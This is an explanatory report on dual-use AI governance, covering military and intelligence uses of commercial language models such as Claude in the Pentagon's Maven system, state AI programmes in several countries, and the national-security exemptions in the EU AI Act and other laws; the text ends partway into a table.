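# Can governments control dual-use AI while their own militaries and intelligence agencies develop it?

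## What is dual-use AI, and what are states building with it?

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence that serves both civilian and military or intelligence purposes, often with no change to the model. The term "dual-use" comes from trade law. The European Union's 2021 export regulation applies it to goods, software and technology "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", from machine tools to encryption software. Navigation and translation software have fitted that description for years, but general-purpose language models fit it more completely. Such a model, trained on an enormous body of text and code, can follow instructions to answer questions, write software and operate other programs, whether for a hospital or an air force. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few private firms build most of them, including Anthropic, Google,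 OpenAI and xAI in the United States.

Governments are under pressure to regulate dual-use AI, but they are also among its most eager customers. The same government can have a ministry drafting rules for frontier models and an army that wants to use those models with as few restrictions as possible.

Older control regimes developed around physical materials, and several of their assumptions do not hold for AI. Highly enriched uranium, for example, can fuel a research reactor or a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats an amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the point where it can no longer rule out a weapon. Inspectors can weigh uranium, enriching it takes a large plant, and material in a reactor cannot be in a warhead at the same time. A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters, and whoever holds the file can copy it and keep the original. Repurposing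 the model may need no engineering, only a different typed instruction. Where instructions fall short, further training on a smaller, specialised set of data adjusts the parameters for a fraction of the original training cost. Use is also easy to hide, because a data centre that summarises tax law looks much like one that ranks military targets when seen from outside.

The contrast has limits. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their best models on servers that they or their partners control, so most people can use those models but can't copy them. But developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can run and modify the models, and nobody can recall them. Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, is physical, like uranium. Officials can count chips, and very few factories make the best ones, which is why so many proposals for controlling AI focus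 on hardware.

### One model in three settings

Anthropic's Claude is probably the best-documented case of a single model being used for both civilian and military work. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, pointed out that the model that helps people with marketing emails and dinner recipes was also used in the attacks on Iran.

In commercial coding, for example, a software company might give Claude access to its code and ask it to repair a fault in the billing system. The model reads the relevant files, writes a change, runs the company's tests and tries again if any fail. A programmer then reviews the result. If a mistake still gets through, customers complain and the company restores the old version.

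The logistics example is US Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops and cargo for the whole American military. When Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran, began on February 28, 2026, the command put data scientists beside the officers on the floor of its operations centre. They produced about 33 small applications in the first two weeks, according to *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). They worked inside the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that combines satellite imagery, ship and flight tracking and classified intelligence in one interface. One tool read incoming State Department cables and picked out those that affected bases and overflight restrictions. It later also produced a daily briefing that summarised the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in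 about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours. Transcom's data chief, Ryan Samuelson, gave the credit to Palantir's platform. Claude was the language model inside Maven at the time, so it is a fair inference that Claude did the reading. A commercial shipping line could plausibly use a tool for either job.

Target analysis also happens in Maven. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the steps, based on an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets to available munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences of strikes, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff issue orders to units. Maven compresses several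 of these stages.

Sources disagree about how much of this Claude did. Defense One describes it as a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not itself recommend targets. Separate, purpose-built models detect objects in imagery, and much of Maven predates language models. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders could use the combined system to list radar stations or missile batteries, rank them by importance, and get updated lists within minutes of a damage report. The Jerusalem Post, relaying another newspaper's report, says Claude itself suggested hundreds of targets with precise coordinates. Defense One's and Klare's accounts are compatible if Klare is describing the whole system and Claude is the part that turns a commander's request into queries. The Post's second-hand account is harder to reconcile with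 the other two.

The model's parameters can be identical in all three settings, and it uses the same skill in each, reading more than people have time for and turning plain-language requests into operations on data or code. The settings differ in the data the model receives, the software it can operate, who checks its answers and how long they have, and whether outsiders will ever hear of a mistake. On the first day of the Iran campaign, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment was that US intelligence maps failed to show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. Defense One argues that the process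 ran faster than people could validate its inputs. Testing the language model would not have revealed the outdated map or the lack of time for validation.

The Pentagon has since shown how replaceable the model is. It barred Anthropic after a dispute over contract terms, and by September 2026 all the Maven work had moved to other companies' models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but nobody disputes that the switch took months and left Maven running.

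### What "control" covers

People who argue about controlling dual-use AI often mean different things by control. Some mean restricting access, which involves deciding which companies, individuals and foreign buyers can obtain a powerful model or the chips to train one. Export controls, the legal limits on sending goods, software or know-how abroad, are one way to do this. Others mean binding the state's own agencies, so that an army or intelligence service uses AI only within limits that somebody outside it can enforce. Still others mean limiting rival states, using treaties, informal bargains or threats to influence what another government builds and deploys with its own resources.

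A government can succeed at one of these and fail at another. It might keep advanced chips out of a rival's laboratories but place no effective limit on what its own spies do with the same chips. Two nuclear powers could agree to keep AI out of launch decisions while criminals go on downloading open-weight models. The removal of Claude, a real but small-scale example, showed that the Pentagon has considerable power over what its own staff run on classified systems, but it didn't stop anyone else from using Claude. One US official told Vincent that they paid for Claude privately and did in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems.

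The jobs also conflict. A military that buys its AI from commercial suppliers has a reason to want those suppliers strong and lightly constrained. The War Department's press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* states that American leadership in AI "depends on a thriving domestic ecosystem of capable model developers". (The War Department is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Defense Department.) *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That answer is unsurprising from an official whose job is to speed up military adoption, but the same government also has to decide whether a slowdown would be wise.

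### The American programmes

A state programme is AI that a military or intelligence agency develops, adapts or buys for its own use. American programmes are the easiest to trace, because the Pentagon announces its contracts and its officials talk to trade reporters.

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. CDAO (2025) said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a task of many steps by itself. It also described a "commercial-first approach" and said staff could already use language models through an Army workspace and through Maven. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the department did not specify which missions the work would support. Together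 the contracts allow up to $800 million in spending, but the announcement does not show how much the companies will receive.

The department's AI Acceleration Strategy then set out seven "Pace-Setting Projects". According to the War Department's summary, they include drone swarms, battle-management agents, faster conversion of intelligence into weapons, and GenAI.mil, a portal that gives ordinary staff access to commercial models. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified material, and the department expects staff to use ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

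GenAI.mil is certainly in wide use, but how much work people do with it is much less clear. Before the second Trump administration, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had tried the portal and about half a million used it nearly every day, according to an official in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). Within a day, Graham reported another official's claim of more than 2 million users in a single week, which cannot also be right if both officials counted users the same way. The department also says its people have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, but the official who pays for Claude at home complained of being unable to build any.

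On May 1, 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026), the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information classified up to secret, and level 7 covers higher classifications. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the department would use the new tools. ChatGPT and Grok are now known to run in Maven. In September, officials described plans, not yet carried out, to extend frontier models across the secret and top-secret networks and into Special Access Programs, the most tightly held category.

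Maven, which has the longest record, began in 2017 as a project to sort drone footage. Google left in 2018 after employees objected, and Palantir took over. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven's users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, and that its contract ceiling now exceeds $1 billion. Officials say it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, but that number is the White House's total for the whole campaign, not a count of targets the software proposed. Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley* that the platform is now also used for support work in readiness, budgeting and logistics.

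The Autonomous Warfare Command, by contrast, hardly exists yet. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, as a four-star headquarters that would unite the military's scattered drone efforts. It would hold "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over buying and careers that normally belong to the Army or the Navy. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes Hegseth describing the lesson of Ukraine as "the need for a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". Each service is to set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

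A memo of November 30 set deadlines for the command. The Pentagon is to consult Congress on the new powers by December 31, send President Trump its choice of commander by January 7, and reach an initial capability by October 1, 2027. Myers (2026) reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that a new combatant command needs legislation and that the start-up money depends on a budget bill that may not pass. Under the memo, if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The department therefore intends to do some of the work without a new law, although the secretary can delegate only powers he already has.

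### China

China's counterpart to the commercial-first approach is older and broader. Military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in the mid-2010s, aims to move technology, people and money in both directions between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Xi has chaired a central commission for it since 2017. The policy shows that China's leaders wanted the two sectors to work together and were frustrated that they were so separate. It does not give the People's Liberation Army (PLA) automatic access to everything a Chinese company makes, although American officials sometimes talk as if it did. Purchase records are better evidence of what has happened in practice.

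In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 343 AI-related contracts among PLA purchases from 2020, for uses such as autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance and target recognition. From these they estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Many of the suppliers were young private companies. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of the same centre examined 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024, and again found newer private vendors alongside the big state-owned defence groups.

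Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose language models are open-weight. Tenders show what a unit wanted to buy, not whether the system was delivered or worked. In July 2026, C4ISRNET carried a report that Chinese defence researchers had used American models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, to train military systems.

### Britain, Israel, Russia and Ukraine

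The United Kingdom has published its plans but has yet to carry out most of them. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, at a cost of about £1 billion, to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. The Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir that September. As in the United States, commercial suppliers provide most of the underlying software.

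Israel has used military AI, but the details are disputed. Responsible Statecraft, an outlet that campaigns for military restraint, says Israeli forces in Gaza largely ignored a 10 percent false-positive rate in Lavender, a system for identifying suspected militants. The Israeli military has called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and has denied using AI to identify militants. Both descriptions could apply to the same software, since officers can use a database that scores people as a target list. The Guardian reported in 2025 that Israel's signals-intelligence unit, in an exception to the commercial trend, had trained its own language model on intercepted Arabic conversations, which no company could have supplied.

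Russia's defence ministry set up an AI department in 2022, but its spending is opaque and official claims about autonomous weapons are poor evidence. Captured hardware is somewhat better evidence. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, used an American-designed Nvidia module to find targets, though Ukraine is a party to the war, so its report also deserves some caution. According to a September 2026 Defense One headline, Russia is using US-built AI for drones, cyberattack bots and fake news.

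Ukraine created a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2024 and runs an agency, Brave1, that connects start-ups with front-line units. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies studied the results in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She found that small models running on cheap chips guide drones through the last stretch of flight, after a person has picked the target and when jamming would otherwise cut the link. This raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. She did not find full autonomy in general use on the battlefield. These drones do not use frontier models, and controls aimed at the largest models would not cover models small enough to run on a drone.

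### What states buy and what they still build

James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy under secretary for research and engineering, recalled in September 2026 that the department used to rely on "homebrew, bespoke models" from places such as the Air Force Research Laboratory. Then it bought frontier models, and the number of users rose about twentyfold. Marketing and pressure from above surely explain part of the increase (one official refuses to see staff who have not run their work through AI at least once), but quality must explain much of it. Commercial developers spread the cost of training across customers worldwide and hire people few ministries can afford. Smaller states are at an even greater financial disadvantage. Commercial developers also move quickly. Michael complained about relying on Anthropic alone because the leader changes "every month", and a defence laboratory on a multi-year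 budget would have trouble keeping up with any of them.

States mostly keep for themselves the data and networks used with the model. They collect intelligence, maintain target databases and no-strike lists, and run secure networks. They also commission narrow models for jobs with no civilian market, such as detecting military objects in satellite imagery, though contractors usually write the code.

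The Pentagon may next acquire its own data centres. Mazol said the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, so it has asked Congress to fund "AI Arsenal", a programme of data centres that the government would own and contractors would operate. If Congress funds it, the Pentagon will be able to train a commercial model further on secret material, which would produce a partly state-built model that no outside tester could examine.

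States keep secret most of what one would want to know about the AI programmes they already use. In the first week of the Iran campaign, the public learned of Claude's role from unnamed sources. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a reprint of Washington Post reporting, cites two of them for the claim that most parts of the military used it daily. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) said at the time that the Pentagon had not clarified exactly how it used the model. Many articles repeated these reports, which can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Admirals and officials later confirmed on the record that AI sifts data and speeds up targeting. They have not said how many targets software proposed, how often reviewers rejected one, or how long each review took.

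Budgets are also unclear, because contract ceilings are public but spending on classified work mostly is not. Names also keep changing. In November 2026, the office that had signed the July 2025 contracts became the Super Intelligence Office, according to a Pentagon notice on Newsroom America. The gaps in public information also distort comparisons between countries. The PLA leaves its most sensitive purchases out of public tenders, and intelligence agencies everywhere publish almost nothing, so the contents of any list of known programmes depend as much on what each country publishes as on how advanced its work is.

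## Why do civilian AI laws exempt military and intelligence uses?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, is the world's most extensive civilian AI law. It sorts AI systems by risk, banning a few practices and putting heavy duties on "high-risk" systems in fields such as policing, hiring and border control. It also sets separate duties for general-purpose models. Article 2(3), the national-security exemption, excludes military, defence and intelligence uses, so the Act does not apply to an army that uses AI to pick targets.

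The EU exempts these uses partly for constitutional reasons. It can legislate only where its member states have given it the power by treaty, and under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments have defended that sentence for years, often against the EU's own court. But the treaty does not set how wide an exemption must be, and countries with no such treaty have written similar exemptions.

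### Article 2(3), clause by clause

*Article 2*, as amended in July 2026, addresses national security in three sentences. The first excludes anything outside the scope of EU law from the Act and preserves member states' national-security powers, "regardless of the type of entity" that carries out the work. Most of this restates the treaty, but the phrase about entities goes further by extending the exemption to private contractors working for an intelligence service.

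The second sentence contains the main exemption. It excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as people supply, deploy or use them "exclusively" for defence, military or national-security work, whether or not anyone has modified them. "In so far" means that one use of a system can be exempt while another is not. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm that the exemption depends on the purpose, not the user. The Act could therefore arguably cover an army's recruitment software, but it does not cover AI that a private company uses to spy on behalf of the state.

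The third sentence covers foreign systems. The Act normally applies to a provider abroad if people in the EU use its system's output, so an American company could come under the Act because a European defence ministry read the system's analysis. The third sentence prevents that if the ministry uses the output only for exempt purposes.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-liberties group, complained in a briefing (ECNL 2022) that an earlier draft did not make clear whether the exemption covered a system that a company built on its own initiative to sell to armies. The final wording covers such a system if armies and other security buyers are the only intended customers.

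The word "exclusively" constrains vendors but does very little to constrain agencies. Suppose a company offers one facial-recognition product to both police forces and intelligence services. The company has to make the product comply with the Act because policing is not an exempt purpose, but the intelligence service's own use of it remains exempt.

Under *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory passages courts use to interpret the Act, an army's use of a civilian system is exempt, whether or not the army modifies it. A commercial product can therefore enter military service without any new duty under the Act. But if police or a civilian body use a military system, even temporarily, the Act applies and the new user has to ensure compliance.

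### From an army to an airport

Suppose a European company builds a system for its country's army that matches faces from cameras around military bases against a list of suspected saboteurs. While the army is the only user, the Act imposes no duties on the army or the company. The national regulators that enforce the Act, called market surveillance authorities, have no power to ask how accurate the system is. The army must still obey national law and any rules it has set for itself. EU data protection law may also cover some of the data, for instance if a private firm collected the photographs.

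If an army lends a military AI system to the border police for a summer, the EU AI Act applies from the first day, because border control and law enforcement are not exempt purposes. According to the Commission's guidelines, the system's compliance must be verified before the police start using it.

Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces, except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious cases. Even then, police normally need advance approval from a court or an independent authority. The Act's recitals do not count border-control areas as publicly accessible, so police could run the system at a border checkpoint without one of these exceptions, but would need one in the square of the nearest town.

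The Act lists systems that identify people at borders as high-risk, so someone must manage their risks, document the training data, keep logs, test accuracy and make human oversight possible. That is normally the provider, the company or body that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that anyone who gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. This rule is an awkward fit when an army lends a system to the border police, because the Act never classified the system. Recital 24 has much the same effect, however, because it makes the new user responsible. The border police may then find that the army's documentation is secret or was never written.

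They would also have plenty of time to comply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and migration. Systems for public authorities that are already in service by that date have until August 2030 to comply. If the army lends its system this winter, the bans and data protection law apply to the border police at once, but most of the other duties could take more than three years to apply.

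The national data protection authority or a similarly independent body would handle enforcement. The maximum fine for banned practices is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides whether regulators may fine its public bodies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement action over the bans a year after they took effect. A government could also try to avoid the Act by describing the border deployment as a national-security operation. A court might eventually disagree, but probably long after the summer deployment had ended. Frontex, the EU's own border agency, could not use this argument because the Commission says the Act covers its activities.

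Finally, the company sells the system to a private airport. The company is now an ordinary provider with a civilian product, and the airport is what the Act calls a deployer. If the airport only checks that a passenger's face matches her passport, that is verification, which the high-risk list excludes. If it scans the terminal for people on a watch list, the system is high-risk. The company then has to put the system through a conformity assessment before selling it, and the airport has to keep its logs and assign trained people to oversee it. The ban on live recognition covers only law enforcement, so it would not apply unless the airport was acting for the police.

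The market surveillance authority could demand the company's documentation and order the system off the market. The data protection authority could also act, since EU privacy law applies to the airport in full and treats data that identifies a face as especially sensitive. Passengers could complain to either authority. But if the company puts the airport version on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once somebody significantly changes the design. The 2030 deadline for public authorities does not cover a private airport, so an unchanged system could scan the terminal for years without meeting the high-risk duties.

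### General-purpose models sold to both markets

Article 2(3) exempts "AI systems", while the same article's paragraphs on scientific research and pre-release testing exempt "AI systems or AI models". Under the Act, a model is the trained component and a system is the product built around it. In the Iran campaign, Claude was the model and Maven was the system.

A company that sells a general-purpose model to both hospitals and armies in the EU must therefore still follow the Act's rules for models, in Articles 51 to 56. As *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains, these duties are separate from those on AI systems, and they stay with the original developer when another company builds a product on the model. Every developer must supply technical documentation. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, the developer must also evaluate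 it, test it against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules.

This gives the AI Office some authority over the model but very little over what an army does with it. If a model malfunctioned on a classified network and the developer found out, the developer might have to report the incident to the AI Office. But the government concerned would surely argue that its national-security powers come first, and the opening sentence of Article 2(3) supports that argument.

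Read literally, the exemption for "systems" does not cover a model that a company trains for one army and sells to nobody else. A government would again rely on the opening sentence and would probably succeed, though no court has ruled on the point. If the army trains a model itself and keeps it, the model rules do not apply because the model has not been placed on the market.

### What EU judges have done with national-security claims

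On 6 October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice decided two cases in which governments had relied on Article 4(2) to argue that security work fell outside EU law. *Privacy International* concerned British rules that made telecoms companies give the security agencies bulk traffic and location data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where. *La Quadrature du Net*, decided together with a Belgian case, was a challenge to French rules that made companies retain such data on everybody. Several governments argued that the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of communications, could not apply because the rules' purpose was national security.

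The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument. According to its *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), laws that force companies to retain data or hand it over fall within the directive even when intelligence agencies want the data. In *La Quadrature*, the Court wrote that a national-security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable". European Law Blog's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU* (2020) concluded that the exclusion in Article 4(2) is narrow and covers what intelligence agencies do themselves.

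The Court still gave governments much of what they wanted. It allowed them to order general retention when they face a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must be temporary and open to review by a court or an independent body with binding powers. In the same circumstances, the Court also allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic and location data, a task well suited to AI.

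Plixavra Vogiatzoglou thinks the Court's reasoning arguably applies to the AI Act too (*The AI Act National Security Exception*, Verfassungsblog, 2024). On her reading, the Court limited the national-security exception to purely governmental activity, while Article 2(3) of the Act extends it to private companies. The Court was interpreting the EU's treaties, which outrank an ordinary law like the AI Act, so a future judgment could narrow the exemption.

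There is good reason to doubt this. In *La Quadrature*, the Court had to address its own 2006 judgment, which had let transfers of airline passenger data escape EU data protection law on security grounds. It explained that the older data protection directive had excluded state-security processing no matter who carried it out, whereas the ePrivacy Directive called for a distinction between the state and private companies. The AI Act's phrase "regardless of the type of entity" looks much more like the older wording. The 2020 judgments stop a government from using national security to escape a rule that EU legislators have adopted, but it is much less clear that they stop legislators from deciding not to adopt one.

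Other parts of the judgments transfer more easily. The Commission's 2025 guidelines adopt the Court's definition of national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, above all against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Road safety and running the courts do not qualify, and a ministry would have trouble fitting a benefits-fraud system into that definition. The Court also distinguished threats to national security from the general and permanent risk of serious crime, which is a matter of public security and falls under EU law. Vogiatzoglou points out that this distinction is hard to apply because a vendor can't know when it sells a product which kind of threat the product will be used against.

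The judgments may also affect the data that military and intelligence AI runs on. The 2020 limits apply when a law compels phone companies to supply records that an intelligence model analyses, even though the model itself is exempt. They do not cover data that an army gathers with its own drones and antennas. Ashwin Prabu and Marlena Wisniak of ECNL say it is still an open question whether these rulings extend from electronic communications to AI, and they want campaigners to bring cases that would test it (Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*).

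### Exemptions outside EU law

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has 46 member states, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3(2), its parties need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of" their national security interests. This wording is looser than the EU's "exclusively". The activities must still be consistent with international law, including human-rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. Vogiatzoglou finds the exemption hard to justify, because the European Convention on Human Rights, the organisation's founding human-rights treaty, has no general exclusion for national security. States therefore remain answerable under the European Convention for surveillance that uses AI, which makes the exemption narrower in practice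 than it seems.

The United States has no general federal AI law, but the White House budget office issues instructions to federal agencies on their own use of AI. Its April 2025 memorandum does not cover AI that forms part of a "national security system". A federal statute defines that term by function to include systems used for intelligence work, command of military forces or weapons, and systems that handle classified information, but not routine administrative software for payroll, logistics or personnel. Some chatbot use by Pentagon staff on unclassified networks could therefore fall under the civilian rules, while everything on the classified networks is exempt.

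US states have written the binding rules for frontier models, and these rules regulate developers rather than uses. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. It has no general military exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It also lets developers redact published documents to protect national security, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A developer that sells to the Pentagon must still publish its safety framework, but the framework need not discuss what the Pentagon might lawfully do with the model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also regulates large developers, and neither state has authority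 over how the US military uses the models it buys.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI have a similar effect without mentioning the armed forces. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A People's Liberation Army unit running a language model on its own network is not offering a service to the public, so the measures do not apply to it. Other Chinese laws explicitly treat the military separately. The Data Security Law of 2021, for example, leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

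*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers middle powers such as Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and the EU itself, which matter as markets or rule-makers but host no frontier developer. It reports that exemptions comparable to the EU's "recur across the sample". The dataset deliberately excludes defence and national-security rules, because governments often do not publish them and an outsider can't tell a secret rule from a missing one. That makes it hard to say more precisely how common the exemptions are.

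Other findings from the same research suggest that the exemptions often make little practical difference. Only 22 percent of the provisions mapped are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions mapped outside the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated. In many of these countries, the military is exempt from guidance that is voluntary for civilian companies anyway. South Korea is one of the exceptions. Its framework law on AI, in force since January 2026, puts binding duties on companies and excludes AI used only for defence or national security.

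### The arguments about exemption

Recital 24 gives different reasons for exempting armies and intelligence services. For armies, it relies on the treaty and on public international law, which it calls "the more appropriate legal framework" where AI is involved in lethal force. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain. EU states have also committed to reviewing the legality of new weapons before using them. This is a good argument, within limits. The AI Act is mostly a product-safety law, and a conformity assessment can establish how often a system misidentifies a vehicle but not whether a particular strike was proportionate.

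The same argument doesn't work for intelligence services, because most of what they do happens outside armed conflict. The law of war barely applies to a security service that screens its own residents in peacetime. The recital instead relies on state competence, operational needs and "specific national rules", and those rules vary a great deal between countries.

Secrecy is a more practical concern. A public register entry or a commercial audit could help an adversary work out what a surveillance system can and cannot detect. But the Act already handles a milder form of this problem for police forces, which enter their high-risk systems in a non-public section of the EU database and get other exceptions. This suggests that secrecy is a better reason to use inspectors with security clearance than to have no outside inspection. A government might reply that it already has such inspectors and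 doesn't need the EU to duplicate their work, but this is persuasive only where those inspectors have real powers.

Critics mainly object that "national security" is vague enough to cover almost anything. Prabu and Wisniak describe a Spanish case about BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. When a civil-society group asked for its source code in 2018, the government refused and cited national security. Spain's Supreme Court rejected that claim in 2025 and ordered the code's release. Serbia gave the same reason for withholding a social-benefits algorithm from its own equality commissioner. Neither government was using the AI Act's exemption, Article 2(3), since both programs predate the Act and Serbia is not in the EU. In Prabu and Wisniak's most alarming example, Hungary's use of facial recognition against people attending Pride events, the government had not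 claimed national security. The Spanish and Serbian cases are decent evidence that officials will stretch the term when it suits them, but none of the three cases shows abuse of the exemption itself.

The other main objection is that military tools end up in civilian use. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi argues that a compliance check at the point of civilian sale comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developer collected the data or what assumptions went into the design. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify counters that military AI does have rules, since procurement and certification standards for defence systems are in effect mandatory. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX doubts that these standards are enough for systems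 that keep changing after delivery.

Defence ministries do test what they buy, as Gambula says, but they test for things like reliability in the field and compatibility with other equipment. A system could pass all of those tests and still misidentify some groups of travellers more often than others. Besliu also reports that no EU institution has the authority to track AI from the European Defence Fund once a project ends. One of the fund's projects, a €13.5 million system for managing cyber incidents on military networks, is led by the Spanish company Indra, which also markets a separate AI product for both defence and civil infrastructure. Recital 24 would bring a military system under the Act if it were transferred to civilian use, but only if a regulator learned of the transfer.

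### Shared suppliers

Cheverton argued in 2025 that civilian rules still shape defence, even though they don't apply to it, because the same suppliers serve both markets. A company with civilian customers in Europe has to meet the Act's requirements for those customers. It can sell the compliant product to the army too, or pay to develop a second version. Vogiatzoglou suggests that building systems solely for national security, as a way around the Act, might not be profitable. She adds that security agencies may lack the money and capacity to develop them without industry's help, which would leave suppliers largely to decide whether to build separate versions.

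The strength of this effect depends on how cheaply a supplier can separate its markets, and Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. They attribute to Christoph (2026) the view that AI compliance is easy to divide because the trained model stays the same everywhere and only the risk assessments and disclosures change from market to market. On this view, a supplier can give European hospitals the full documentation and an army almost none. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so developers that sign the code will find it cheaper to follow one standard worldwide.

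Civilian AI rules can affect military users too, depending on the duty they impose. If a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities and changes its training because of the results, every customer gets the changed model, including an army. A hospital's duty to supervise the model's output affects only the hospital. Even changes to the model are not always permanent, because developers can adapt it again for a government customer. In June 2025 Anthropic announced versions of Claude for American national-security agencies. These models refuse less often when they work with classified material.

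The effect is also much stronger for general-purpose models than for other military AI. A company that makes only target-recognition software for defence ministries has no civilian product for the Act to regulate, and the small models that steer Ukrainian drones are far below any threshold for systemic risk.

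## What rules bind the military and intelligence agencies themselves?

Agencies exempt from civilian AI law still have rules to follow, but in the United States the executive branch wrote most of them for itself. Congress passes statutes, which bind every agency. The president uses memorandums to tell the national-security agencies how to do their work, and the defence secretary issues directives that apply inside the Pentagon. Congress, the courts and inspectors general (investigators who work inside an agency but also report to Congress) can check whether agencies have obeyed the rules.

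| Layer | Who can change it | Who can waive or block it | Who learns of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
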